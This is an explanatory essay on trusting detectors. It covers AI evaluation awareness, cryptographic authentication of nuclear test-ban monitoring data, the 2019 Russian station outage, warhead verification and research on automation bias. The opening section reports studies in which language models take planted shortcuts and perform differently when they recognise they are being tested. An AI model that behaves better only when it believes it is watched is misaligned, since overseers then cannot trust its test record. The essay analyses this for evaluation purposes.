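In peralice's experiment, Fable 5.2 took a planted shortcut in 34% of attempts at one task. When the task began with a line identifying it as part of a benchmark measuring behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line had almost no effect on the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The author did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

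OpenAI found a difference in the opposite direction. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by two OpenAI researchers, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen. They compared how six models behaved in a test of whether they respect warnings with how they behaved in similar real programming work. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. In 57.0–83.7% of test cases, the models wrote that they were being tested, but they also wrote this in 4.6–23.5% of real cases.

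In that study, the models' success depended on what they thought the test was about. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly recognized that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, presumably because they mistook the warning for a malicious instruction. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match tests to real cases only approximately.

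Developers don't always publish enough to show which way recognising a test shifts a model's results. A post by cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses Anthropic's report on another of its models, Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of audit transcripts, signals inside the model linked its recognition of a test to some choice it made, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. But cheema found little or nothing in the report about whether those choices made the model look better or worse. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that, in another case, an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

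### Is any of this deception?

Sceptics think that using words like "lie" and "deceive" reads too much into such results. Entrevue's *Artificial Intelligence* stresses that the experiment on monitored models did not demonstrate a human-like intent to conceal. The models chose between two ready-made options, and the researchers worded the rule differently for each value, so some of the differences may come from the wording.

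MASK is open to a similar objection. Scale Labs says that 15–25% of the pressure prompts in most categories, and about half in the disinformation category, explicitly ask the model to contradict its belief. A model that writes a false press release on request may be following instructions, as a copywriter would. Ren and colleagues also built the intent to mislead into their scenarios instead of testing for it. The models in OpenAI's study that ignored a real warning because they mistook the purpose of the test seem more confused than deceptive.

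These are good reasons not to infer a hidden motive from a score, but they don't make the behaviour harmless. Evans and colleagues define lying in a way that avoids the dispute about minds. They call a false statement a lie if it was strongly selected for the speaker's benefit, with little or no selection for truth. One sign of this is that the statement would have changed if a different statement had benefited the speaker, but not if the facts had been different.

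An evaluator could test for that pattern in a model that analyses warning data by keeping the sensor readings the same and changing only the verdict the user seems to want. If the model's verdict changed, that verdict would be poor evidence about the sensors, whether or not the model had meant to please anyone. She would need to look for the cause before trying to fix the problem, because a faulty instruction is easy to rewrite, but a tendency from training may return in other situations.

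### What remains of the track record

A detector's track record supports the next verdict only if the past cases resemble the next one in everything that affects its behaviour. If a system behaves differently when it recognises a test, then being a test is itself a relevant difference. Let a be the share of tests that the system recognises:

success in tests = a × success when it recognises the test + (1 − a) × success when it does not

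Suppose a model takes 100 tests, recognises 80 of them as tests and passes all 80, but fails four of the other 20. Its overall failure rate is only 4%, but it fails 20% of the tests it doesn't recognise. If it treats real work like an unrecognised test, it will also fail 20% of the time in use.

A clean record has the same problem. By the rule of three, 3,000 tests without a failure put the failure rate below 0.1%. If the model recognised 2,400 of them as tests, only the other 600 are evidence about real use, and the limit rises to 0.5%. The evaluator usually can't tell which 600. She also can't simply add a safety margin, because OpenAI's models did better in real use than in the test.

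OpenAI now combines fixed tests, monitoring of real use, and other AI agents that search for failures. Monitoring works for programming assistants because they do real work every day. But a model that watches for missile attacks would have only tests and exercises in its record until the first real attack it had to detect.

An ordinary seismic classifier has little to distinguish a test from live operation, because it receives only measurements, and an old recording can supply the same numbers in the same form. A language model may also receive dates, messages and instructions, any of which could reveal a test. To make tests harder to detect, evaluators could hide them in the live data, matching the timing and format of real events. In nuclear test monitoring, a hidden case might take up a few hours of an analyst's time, but in missile warning, a fake attack realistic enough to fool the model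 might also fool the officers on duty.

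## How can a detector be trusted when it stands on another party's land?

The stations closest to a small explosion detect it best, and they may stand in the country that is testing. Even if an instrument reports exactly what it measured, the report is no help if somebody changes it in transit. The host country could cut the cable and send a recording of a quiet day instead. The host also worries that a sealed box supplied by a rival might send home more than measurements of ground movement.

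According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, these worries divided the superpowers early in the Cold War. The United States saw a promise to disarm without adequate control as an empty gesture, while the Soviet Union saw checks on its military without disarmament as espionage. Ordinary encryption could satisfy only one of them. If an American station on Soviet soil encrypted everything it sent, the Soviets couldn't alter the data, but they couldn't tell what the station was sending either. If it sent everything unencrypted, they could read the data and also rewrite it.

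### Letting the host read but not write

In the early 1970s Sandia, the American weapons laboratory, was designing seismic stations to check Soviet compliance with a proposed test ban. Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician there, worked on the problem for nearly two decades. In *A Natural Taxonomy for Digital Information Authentication Schemes*, he says it was apparently the first time anyone needed to authenticate a message without keeping it secret.

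In 1972, every cipher in public use had a single key to both encrypt and decrypt a message. That year Simmons and two colleagues, Stewart and Stokes, found a compromise that worked with such a cipher.

1. The station encrypts its data block by block, mixing each result into the next block, so that the final result depends on the whole message and on a key that only the Americans know.
2. It sends the data in the clear, with a short code derived from that final result attached.
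3. The Americans repeat the calculation and reject the data if their code is different.
4. Later they give the Soviets the key. The Soviets repeat the calculation too, to make sure that the code wasn't a hidden message.

Simmons noticed that the two sides would trust this system for the same reason. To forge data, the Soviets would have to work out the key from the messages and codes they had seen. The Americans would face the same problem if they tried to smuggle out a secret in the code, because they would have to find a key that turned that day's data into the code they wanted.

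The drawback was that the host had to wait for the key. Adleman and Rivest (1978), in *The Use of Public Key Cryptography in Communication System Design*, describe a version in which the Americans would hand over the key at the end of each month. A month was apparently too long, and more frequent exchanges would have made the keys too risky to manage. Simmons describes a refinement that used a new key for every block of data, which cut the delay to little more than a satellite round trip between the two sides. The host still had to take each block on trust during that delay.

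Public-key cryptography removed the wait, because it uses one key to lock a message and a different one to unlock it. Adleman and Rivest, two of the three inventors of the RSA cipher, explain how it would work in a seismic station. A toy version could use 33, the product of the primes 3 and 11, with 7 as the station's secret key and 3 as the public key. If the station measures a 4, it raises 4 to the 7th power, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 16. Anyone can then cube 16, divide by 33 and get 4 back as the remainder.

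A host who wants to report a 5 instead has to find the number whose cube leaves a remainder of 5. The numbers here are small enough that he could try them all and find 14. But when the numbers are hundreds of digits long, nobody has published a practical way to do this on an ordinary computer without knowing the two primes.

He could also send any number at random, since its cube will leave some remainder. Simmons therefore had the station lock the data together with agreed details such as its identity number, the date, the time and the message number, because a random number will almost never unlock to the right date. The secret key would sit with the sensor down a borehole, in a package that erased the key if anyone tampered with it. The Soviets could hold back each message until they had unlocked it and seen that it contained only seismic data.

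### Convincing a third party

Adleman and Rivest thought this met all the requirements, but Simmons found one it did not meet. The Americans had made the secret key, so they could forge messages. That wouldn't matter if they only meant to leave the treaty after catching a test, because they would know the data were real. But if they took the data to the United Nations, the Soviets could say the Americans had made it all up, and the Americans could not prove otherwise.

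Simmons proposed chaining several locks together. The host, the monitor and at least one neutral party would each install their own equipment with its own secret key, and the data would pass through each box in turn. Everyone would have all the unlocking keys, but a forger would need every secret key. The host couldn't disown an incriminating message by publishing its own secret key, because a forger would still need the others. The companion paper, *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (Simmons, 1988), argues that each party then has to trust only the part that it built.

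| Arrangement | Can the host read the data at once? | Can the host forge it in time to fool the monitor? | Can the monitor forge it? | Can outsiders settle a dispute? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor encrypts everything | No | No | Yes | No |
| Open data with a code, key released later | Yes, but not check the code | No | Yes | No |
| Public-key lock made by the monitor | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Chain of locks, one from each party | Yes | No | No | Yes |

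Simmons states a limit to the chain. If every other party conspired against the monitor, they couldn't fool it, because they would lack its key, but the monitor could no longer persuade anyone else.

### What a signature covers

The treaty's stations now use a descendant of this method called a digital signature. Each station sends its readings openly and attaches a code that it computes with a secret key. Anyone with the public key can check that the code matches the readings. According to CTBTO's *International Monitoring System*, every station's data carry such a signature, and the equipment enclosures have devices that detect tampering.

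*Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, from Sandia, recommended public keys for treaties with many members, because with a single shared secret, any state that could check the data could also forge them. A station generates its pair of keys inside a security token and gives out only the public one. The data centre in Vienna and the national data centres can both check the signatures, so a state with its own centre can confirm that the data are intact without relying on Vienna. If a signature fails, the software in Vienna does not use the data to detect events.

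In *Initial CTBT international monitoring system security findings and recommendations* (1996), Draelos advised that commands sent *to* stations should also be authenticated. Otherwise, someone could leave the data alone and instruct a station to change how it operates.

A signature shows that nobody has changed the numbers since the station signed them, but not that the numbers describe the ground or the air. Local institutions operate the stations, so the people beside the instrument often work for the host. They can't easily copy a key out of the token, but they might shake the seismometer, run heavy machinery next to it to drown out weak signals, or put an extra filter in front of an air sampler. The station would then put valid signatures on misleading readings. Simmons set this problem aside in 1988 by assuming that cheats would attack only the data.

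In *Final Report for FY15 Spent Fuel Project Task 12*, Baldwin (2016) discusses instruments that measure spent nuclear fuel with nobody present. He requires signatures on all the output, as well as a secured instrument and control over its surroundings. The signals going into the instrument may also need signatures. He wants specialists to look for weaknesses in the complete system before anyone uses it.

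Earthquakes provide a further check on a seismic station. They happen every day, and the host can't predict when. If the host replaced the live signal with a quiet recording from last week, it would lack today's earthquakes, which stations in other countries have recorded. The host could instead pass on the real signal and remove only the explosion, but that is much harder to do live. Natural radioactivity provides a similar check on air samplers, because air with none would look suspicious.

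Inspectors can also test the equipment itself. Berkeley Lab's *Cybersecurity for Nuclear Arms Control Monitoring and Safeguards Projects* describes differential fuzz testing, a method for checking equipment in a foreign country. The tester feeds large numbers of odd inputs to the equipment and to a second system that should behave identically, then looks for differences. Berkeley Lab lists a January 2026 paper that applies the idea to gamma-ray detectors. Like Volkswagen's software, a doctored detector might behave normally until something activated a secret trigger, so this method can find a trigger only if one of the inputs happens to activate it.

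A station's signature also doesn't guarantee that the data are handled correctly in Vienna. Draelos left open whether the data centre was a single point of failure for the whole system. A bulletin can omit an event even when every signature on the underlying data is valid, and an official can then misreport the bulletin to her minister.

Honesty here has to hold at every step from the sensor to the reader, because a failure at any one step makes the result untrustworthy. The arrangement can work between enemies because neither has to believe in the other's good faith. The host can check for itself that the station sends only seismic data, and the monitor can check that nobody has altered the data.

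### The stations that went quiet

A host can also stop sending data. On 8 August 2019 an explosion during a rocket engine test near Nyonoksa, in northern Russia, killed several people and briefly raised radiation levels. The Russian stations at Dubna and Kirov, the two nearest that monitor the air for radioactive particles, stopped transmitting on 10 August. Two more, Bilibino and Zalesovo, stopped on 13 August. The Fiji Times reported that Russian officials told the CTBTO the first two had "communication and network issues".

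Lassina Zerbo, then head of the CTBTO, published a simulation of where the wind could have carried material from the explosion. In the simulation, the material reached Dubna on 10 August, Kirov on 11 August and Zalesovo on 13 August, so three of the four stations stopped transmitting at about the time they might have detected it. The fourth, Bilibino, in the far east of Siberia, was outside the area shown on the simulation's map.

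Many observers suspected that Russia had taken the stations offline on purpose. The Moscow Times (2019) reported that Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association thought Moscow probably wanted to hide technical details of the missile's propulsion. Anne Pellegrino, an analyst at a research centre in Monterey, told DW that the stations had probably kept recording without sending the results. The Kremlin said there was nothing to worry about, according to Reuters' *Kremlin says no cause for alarm after nuclear sensors go offline* (2019).

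The natural first question is how likely several detectors are to fail independently at the same time, as in the title of Arms Control Wonk's *The Odds of Simultaneous Multiple Independent Detector Failures* (2019). Russia had seven such detectors, according to Webb's *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns* (2019). If each is out of order 5% of the time and they fail independently, at least four will be out at once on only about one day in 5,200. But stations in one country may share a communications network, in which case one fault can silence several of them. The calculation makes four separate accidents very unlikely, but that was not the explanation Russia gave.

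Comparing the two remaining explanations is more useful. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an observer thought there was a 10% chance that Russia would try to hide the accident, and a 50% chance that it would silence these stations if it did. If a shared fault had only a 1% chance of occurring in those few days, the outage would raise the probability of a cover-up from 10% to about 85%. If that chance were 10%, the probability would rise only to about 36%. A complete record of earlier outages would have shown how common shared faults were, so it would have been better evidence than any official's statement.

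The gap did not show that Russia had tested a nuclear weapon, and according to Arms Control Wonk's post, Russia had not. The gap did not hide the explosion either, since Bellona reported that four stations in the treaty's network detected an event that coincided with the explosion. On 26 August, the University of Vienna (2019) updated its web page on the accident to say that fission isotopes pointed to a reactor.

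On 20 August Zerbo said that Bilibino and Peleduy, another Russian station, were working again and sending the missing data. If a station signs each measurement as it makes it, data that arrive ten days late are as safe from alteration as data that arrive on time. But the delay gives the host time to look at the results first and decide which to release. Numbering the messages helps reveal whether any are missing, and Sandia National Laboratories (2019) includes a counter for this purpose in its design for other monitoring sensors.

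The gap left by a missing message still doesn't reveal what the message contained. A report of clean air is evidence about the air, however weak, but a missing report is evidence only about the station or its operators. If an official writes "no radioactivity detected" in both cases, the second entry presents a failure to measure as a result.

### Checking a warhead without seeing it

Test monitoring works because the host can let everyone read the seismic data. Verifying warheads is harder. If two states agree to dismantle some, an inspector has to confirm that each object is a real warhead, but the radiation measurements that would show this could also reveal how to build one.

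One answer is an information barrier. A detector measures the object behind a screen, a computer compares the result with what a warhead should produce, and the inspector sees only a green or red light. Both sides have to trust the computer. The host worries that it is storing the measurements, and the inspector worries that it will show green whenever the host wants it to. Each side would like to examine the machine alone afterwards, but neither can let the other do so.

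Sandia's "Red Box" project takes a less drastic approach. *Novel Authentication of Monitoring Data Through the use of Secret and Public Cryptographic Keys* describes a box that verifies that the data came from authentic equipment, signs them and gives them to the host, who may black out sensitive parts before passing them on. The monitor can be confident that what remains is genuine, but it still has to decide what to make of the missing parts, as it did in 2019.

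In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a method that never records the secret. It borrows from the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic technique for convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The inspector compares the object with a reference warhead that both sides accept as real. A beam of neutrons passes through each into a bank of simple detectors that count neutrons without electronics.

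Before the inspection, the host secretly loads each detector with a starting count. Suppose the agreed total is 10,000 and the host knows that about 3,000 neutrons will get through one part of a real warhead. He loads 7,000 into the detector behind that part, and 2,000 into a detector behind a part that will let 8,000 through. After the exposure, a real warhead brings every detector to about 10,000, and these equal counts reveal nothing about the design. If a fake lets 3,600 neutrons through the first part, that detector ends up at 10,600.

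The random scatter in the counts must not reveal anything either. Neutron counts vary by roughly the square root of their average, so totals near 10,000 should scatter by about 100. If the host loaded exactly 7,000 every time, only the 3,000 from the measurement would vary, and the total would scatter by about 55. An inspector who repeated the measurement could work backwards from 55 to 3,000. The host therefore has to load the detectors by a process that is random in the same way as the measurement. The sum of the two counts then varies in that way too, so the total scatters by about 100 whatever the warhead looks like.

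A dishonest host might load one bank of detectors to suit a fake. To prevent this, he must supply two banks, and the inspector tosses a coin to decide which goes behind the reference and which behind the object. Half the time, the doctored bank ends up behind the wrong item. Over ten rounds with fresh detectors, he would escape only once in 1,024 attempts. Each time he was caught, the uneven picture would also reveal part of the design, so the method protects the host's secrets only if he is honest.

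In 2016 Sébastien Philippe, with Goldston, Glaser and Francesco d'Errico, demonstrated the comparison on arrangements of steel and aluminium cubes. Research & Development World describes a different device, from Sandia, that compares two objects directly. The objects stand on opposite sides of a single detector inside a patterned cylinder, and the pattern on one half is the inverse of the pattern on the other. The images of identical objects cancel out, so the count stays constant and the detector stores only noise. The monitor can therefore watch the data live. If the objects differ, the remaining signal contains information about the difference.

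Metal cubes are very different from warheads, and a neutron image can't reliably distinguish weapons-grade uranium from ordinary uranium, because both let fast neutrons through about equally well. Inspectors would need a further measurement, for instance of the neutrons that fission gives off. A match also can't show that the reference is real, because two copies of the same fake would match. Inspectors could reduce that risk by choosing the reference themselves, at random, from missiles on active duty. To be sure of passing, a cheating state would have to put fakes on those missiles too, leaving them without working weapons.

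## How well do people judge when to rely on a detector?

The person who reads a detector's result can make the wrong decision even when a station on foreign soil sends genuine data and the software in Vienna processes them correctly. She may dismiss a true alarm because the last ten were false. When the software is wrong, she may accept its result because it has been right for years.

In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) reviewed research on people relying on automation too much or too little, and argued that designers should aim for appropriate reliance, not simply for more trust. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* relied on a faulty navigation system, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills made the opposite mistake and rejected automated controllers that would have helped them.

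Trust and reliance do not always go together. Lee and See point out that an operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on. People may also rely on a machine without trusting it. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) reports that some pilots said a false automated alert would not make them shut down an engine, then shut one down after such an alert in a flight simulator. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) describes people who claimed to distrust a machine's advice but still changed their judgements to match it. A questionnaire about trust is therefore a poor guide to what an analyst will do.

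Trust can also be too general. Suppose a detector finds 95% of large explosions and 10% of small ones. An official who is moderately confident in everything it reports trusts it too little about large explosions and too much about small ones, though her confidence might be about right on average.

### Alarms and silence

People depend on a detector both when it raises an alarm and when it doesn't. *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) uses "compliance" for acting on an alarm and "reliance" for relaxing when there isn't one, though most writers use "reliance" for both.

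In Meyer's analysis, a sensible operator acts on alarms more readily when a larger share of them are real, and false alarms lower that share. She relaxes more during silence when it more often means that nothing has happened, and misses make that less likely. If a smoke alarm goes off whenever someone makes toast but has never missed a fire, its owner has reason to doubt the siren but not to worry when it is quiet.

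In experiments, people don't keep their responses to alarms and to silence fully separate. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) describes a 2007 experiment by Dixon and colleagues in which one aid's errors were all false alarms and another's were all misses. The misses affected only how people responded to silence, while the false alarms affected how they responded to both alarms and silence. People with the false-alarm aid also did worse on a second task than people with no aid.

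*On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, 2012) found the same asymmetry with aids that made both kinds of error. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred grids of nine digits. Each grid appeared for two seconds, after a red cue for "threat" or a green cue for "no threat". When only 75% of the red cues were correct, the students did not use the green cues to decide that an image was safe, although 90% of the green cues were correct. When 95% of the red cues were correct, they did use the green ones. The accuracy of the green cues made no difference to how they responded to the red ones.

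In all four versions of the experiment, the students would have distinguished the images better by ignoring them and always pressing the button the cue indicated. They gave the cue too little weight, even when it was right at least 90% of the time.

These results complicate the advice to set a low alarm threshold wherever alarms are easy to check. False alarms take time to check, and they may also make people doubt the detector when it reports nothing. In Vienna that doubt could be useful, since the analysts are supposed to search for missed events anyway. It would be more harmful in a job where one person watches several systems and can't keep checking the quiet ones.

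### Crying wolf

After many false alarms, people may stop responding to alarms, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. Schuler describes four experiments in which Manzey and colleagues (2014) had people run a simulated chemical plant. Between 10% and 90% of the alarms were real, depending on the group. When participants could not check the alarms, they ignored many of them if few were real. When they could look up further information, they ignored far fewer, even when checking took more effort. But they began to ignore alarms again when the researchers gave them more work to do at the same time.

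Most alarms for very rare events are false, so ignoring one is a mistake only when the effort of checking it is small compared with the harm of missing a real event. The experiments suggest that analysts in Vienna are fairly well protected from the cry-wolf effect on an ordinary day, because they can check every event against the original recordings. They would be more vulnerable during a long series of aftershocks, when a government might choose to hide a test.

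According to Schuler, Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon (2007) combined 35 results from 20 studies and found that an aid tended to help people if it was right more than about 70% of the time. Below that level, people tended to do worse than they would have done alone. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, note that people may continue to depend on such an aid when they would do better to ignore it.

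The 70% figure is only a rough estimate. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, repeated the exercise more formally for the US Federal Aviation Administration, using 12 studies. Their best estimate was 65%, with a 95% confidence interval of 39% to 72%.

Rein and colleagues also had trouble applying it. The agency wanted to know whether a program that predicts when aircraft will come too close together was good enough to show to more air traffic controllers. The program scored above the whole interval if they gave it credit for every pair of aircraft it correctly did not flag, and below the whole interval if they gave it no credit for those pairs. A nuclear-test detector has the same problem in a more extreme form, because almost none of the events it handles are tests. The share of alarms that are real would be a more useful measure, but Rein and colleagues could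 find no reliable cut-off for it.

### When the target almost never appears

An analyst is supposed to find any explosion the detector misses, but people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people searched cluttered images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Trained radiologists and airport screeners show the same tendency.

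Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, found an even larger difference in millions of searches from a game about airport security. Players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared in more than 1% of searches. They found only 27% of those that appeared in fewer than 0.15%, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Nuclear explosions make up an even smaller share of the events in Vienna's reviewed bulletin, about one-ninetieth of 0.15%.

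The comparison makes the analysts' position look worse than it is, because they search for events of every kind and find some every day. They may give an explosion that looks like an ordinary small event the same attention as any other event. The rarity of explosions should matter more when someone has to recognise that an event is unusual.

A good detector makes it harder for a person to catch what it misses. Suppose software catches 95% of tests, and a person searches the remaining events for the ones it missed. If one event in 365,000 is a test, only about one in 7.3 million of the remaining events will be. The person therefore gets almost no practice at finding tests.

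Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. People may stop searching sooner when targets are rare, or become more reluctant to call a doubtful object a target. In one experiment, searchers who could correct their last answer caught many of their misses, which suggests that they had pressed the button too quickly. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most misses to attention drifting from the task.

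Most attempts to solve the problem have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several: filming the searchers, making them wait before answering, showing them half the image at a time, and telling them which parts they had not yet looked at. Becker and colleagues had more success with planted targets. They asked 102 students to look for a T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which had a T. When they added 50 displays with known targets and told the students afterwards where each target was, the students found more of the real targets. False alarms did not increase, although *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that they did with an earlier version of the method.

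In the next experiment, students looked for both Ts and Os, and they improved mostly at finding whichever letter the researchers had planted more often. Airport screeners already see fictitious weapons projected into images of real luggage. A test-monitoring centre could insert simulated explosions into its data in the same way, but analysts might learn to find only the kind of explosion that the developers had imagined. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, planting cases did not help readers find more cancers than the simpler precaution of having two people read each image.

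### An experiment modelled on a nuclear crisis

An undergraduate thesis tested how people use machine advice in a setting much closer to attack warning. The student gave 113 people five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. For each crisis, participants read 25 early-warning indicators, estimated the chance that North Korea would launch a nuclear attack, and decided whether to strike first. They had one minute and 45 seconds per crisis.

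Some participants saw only the indicators. Others also saw a risk assessment that they believed came from a language model trained on military data. The student had written or altered these assessments to control the model's apparent conclusions.

After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had launched. For one group, the machine's advice was good in all four. For another, it failed once, when the machine gave a very high risk estimate for a crisis that was plainly not dangerous. In the fifth crisis, the indicators again gave little cause for alarm, but the machine estimated a 67% chance of an attack and recommended striking first.

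| What participants had seen in the first four crises | Share who launched in the fifth | Number of people that fits these shares |
|---|---|---|
| No machine advice | 8.8% | 3 of 34 |
| Consistently good machine advice | 31.4% | 11 of 35 |
| Machine advice that failed once | 9.1% | 4 of 44 |

The machine based its assessment entirely on the 25 indicators, so it had no information that the participants lacked. Following its advice when those indicators pointed the other way is an example of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation against other available evidence. The advice also changed how people read the evidence. Participants who had seen only good advice estimated the risk as higher than those with no advice did, so they were not simply following advice they disagreed with.

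They had little reason for so much confidence, because a machine that gives wrong advice half the time will still get four crises in a row right about once in 16 attempts. One failure in four isn't much more informative, but it brought the launch rate back to that of people with no advice. The failure was obvious, and Everett and colleagues report that people quickly lose trust in a machine that gets an easy task wrong.

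The groups were small, so the size of the effect is uncertain. A rough 95% confidence interval for the increase in launches after good advice runs from 5 to 41 percentage points. About two thirds of the participants had no relevant expertise, and answering a survey is very different from deciding whether to start a nuclear war. Real leaders might be more careful, but they would also be under more stress, and they might have seen the machine perform well for years instead of four times.

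The experiment also had no group that received the same advice from a human expert. Perhaps just as many people would have launched if a respected general had put the risk at 67%. The problem would then be deference to advisers of any kind, and replacing the machine with a person would not solve it.

Another limitation is that the only test was a case where the machine was wrong, so people who had learned to ignore it would have done as well as people who had learned to judge when to rely on it. Nobody knows whether those who had seen it fail once would have listened to a correct warning.

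The student ran the same survey on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old, ten times each in every condition. Without advice, neither model launched in the fifth crisis. After consistently good advice, GPT-3.5 launched nine times out of ten and GPT-4 four times. In five of its nine launches, GPT-3.5 cited the warning data as the reason and didn't mention the other machine's advice. Newer models may behave differently, but a warning centre that used one model to check another should at least hide the first model's verdict from the second.

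In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with advice from either a human analyst or an algorithm. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject the algorithm. Automation bias appeared among those who knew a little, then levelled off among those who knew the most. Task difficulty also mattered, as did describing the adviser, human or machine, as highly competent.

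This could mean that a short introductory course on AI would make officers more likely to follow a machine blindly. But Horowitz and Kahn did not assign people to learn about AI, so those who knew more may have differed in other ways. The participants were members of the public, not officers, and misidentifying an aircraft in a survey has no consequences.

### What medicine adds

Doctors can eventually find out which of their patients were ill, so medicine offers better evidence about what happens when professionals use a machine. Stein describes a randomised study in which clinicians in 13 American states diagnosed patients from written cases. Advice from an accurate AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, but advice from a systematically biased one lowered it by 11.3 points. If the overall effect were a weighted average of these two, the advice would lower accuracy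 once the model was biased in more than about 20–28% of cases.

Stein reports that experts are generally less prone to automation bias than novices, but this does not mean that professional skill removes the bias. In another experiment, trainee doctors' accuracy in reading heart traces fell from 57% to 48% when the researchers gave them wrong computer advice.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, found that a person and a machine together did better on average than the person alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, even though each can catch the other's mistakes. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making decisions. The combination tended to beat both partners when the person was better than the machine, and to do worse than the machine alone when the machine was better.

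A little algebra shows why this is likely. Suppose there are two possible verdicts and the machine is right with probability m. The person accepts a share a of its correct verdicts and overrules a share o of its wrong ones. Then:

accuracy together = m × a + (1 − m) × o

This is higher than m only if:

o / (1 − a) > m / (1 − m)

A person who can overrule a machine improves on its accuracy only if she is sufficiently more likely to overrule a wrong verdict than a correct one. If the machine is right 95% of the time, she has to be more than 19 times as likely. Someone who overrules 60% of its wrong verdicts and 5% of its correct ones is only 12 times as likely, so she lowers accuracy to about 93%. With a machine that is right 70% of the time, the same person would raise accuracy to about 85%.

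For nuclear tests, this calculation is too strict about people overruling the detector, because it counts every error equally. An analyst can reasonably overrule a verdict of "earthquake" far more often than the formula allows, as long as this leads to another check and not an accusation.

Breast screening shows how a machine can help without anyone having to decide each time whether to overrule it. In MASAI, a Swedish trial of more than 105,000 women, researchers randomly assigned half to the usual procedure, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. For the other half, software scored the mammograms for risk, then two radiologists read those with the highest scores and one read the rest. The radiologists could see the software's results.

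Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported that screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the group with software, compared with 5.0 in the other group. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings with the software, and the share of healthy women called back was almost the same (1.5% compared with 1.4%).

More detections need not mean fewer dangerous misses, because some tumours grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm. Gommers and colleagues (2026) therefore also counted the cancers diagnosed between screenings, after a negative result. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the group screened with the software and 1.76 in the other group. This showed that screening with the software was not appreciably worse, but the difference could be due to chance.

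In the trial, screening also caught 80.5% of cancers with the software and 73.8% without it. The software group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer found between screenings, so most of the improvement comes from tumours that might not have appeared for years, if ever. The trial is still far better evidence than anyone has for a nuclear-test detector, because it measured misses by following the women for two years and tested the whole procedure, including whatever automation bias the radiologists had.

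A trial like this doesn't show how using a detector affects people's own skill. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four centres in Poland that had introduced software for spotting growths in the bowel. They compared only the examinations that doctors did without the software, before and after its introduction. The share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

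The doctors may have come to depend on the software to direct their attention. But the study compared two periods and was not a randomised trial, so changes in patients or workload could account for some of the fall. If the effect is real, a centre that counts on its analysts to take over when the software fails should have them work without it regularly and measure how well they do.

### Which remedies help?

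Letting people see the machine fail has the most direct evidence behind it. It worked in the nuclear-crisis experiment, and Stein reports that pilots benefit more from training with deliberate failures than from warnings that failures can happen, although the bias does not disappear. The training also has to include correct alarms that look doubtful, or people may only learn to distrust the machine. In experiments Schuler describes, people sharply reduced their use of an aid when it became less reliable, but were slower to use it more when it improved.

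Another remedy is to tell people how often the machine is right. Schuler compared people who were told these figures with people who had to learn from experience, and found that the first group adjusted their behaviour slightly faster. The benefit was small, but his participants found out after each decision whether the aid had been right. Someone watching for nuclear tests rarely finds out, so she has less experience to learn from and more to gain from a stated figure, provided it is correct.

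The figure can also mislead on its own, because an analyst who reads that only one alarm in several hundred is real may stop checking alarms that are still worth her time.

Explanations have helped less than many people hoped. In the study of American clinicians, biased advice lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without an explanation and by 9.1 points with one, a difference that could have been due to chance. According to Everett and colleagues, the evidence on whether explanations increase trust is mixed. Even if they did increase it, that would help only when the machine was right.

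Bad advice from a machine can mislead people even when they judge the case before seeing it. Stein reports that in several studies that recorded clinicians' first answers, the clinicians still changed a correct answer to a wrong one after seeing the advice in 6% to 11% of cases. The main value of recording a first judgement is that supervisors can see how often people abandoned a right answer after seeing the advice, how often they corrected a wrong one, and whether their unaided skill is declining.

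This takes time, because someone has to do the work the software was meant to save. The centre in Vienna could do it for a random sample of days. An officer with a few minutes to assess a missile warning could at most note her first impression of the raw sensor data before seeing the machine's result.

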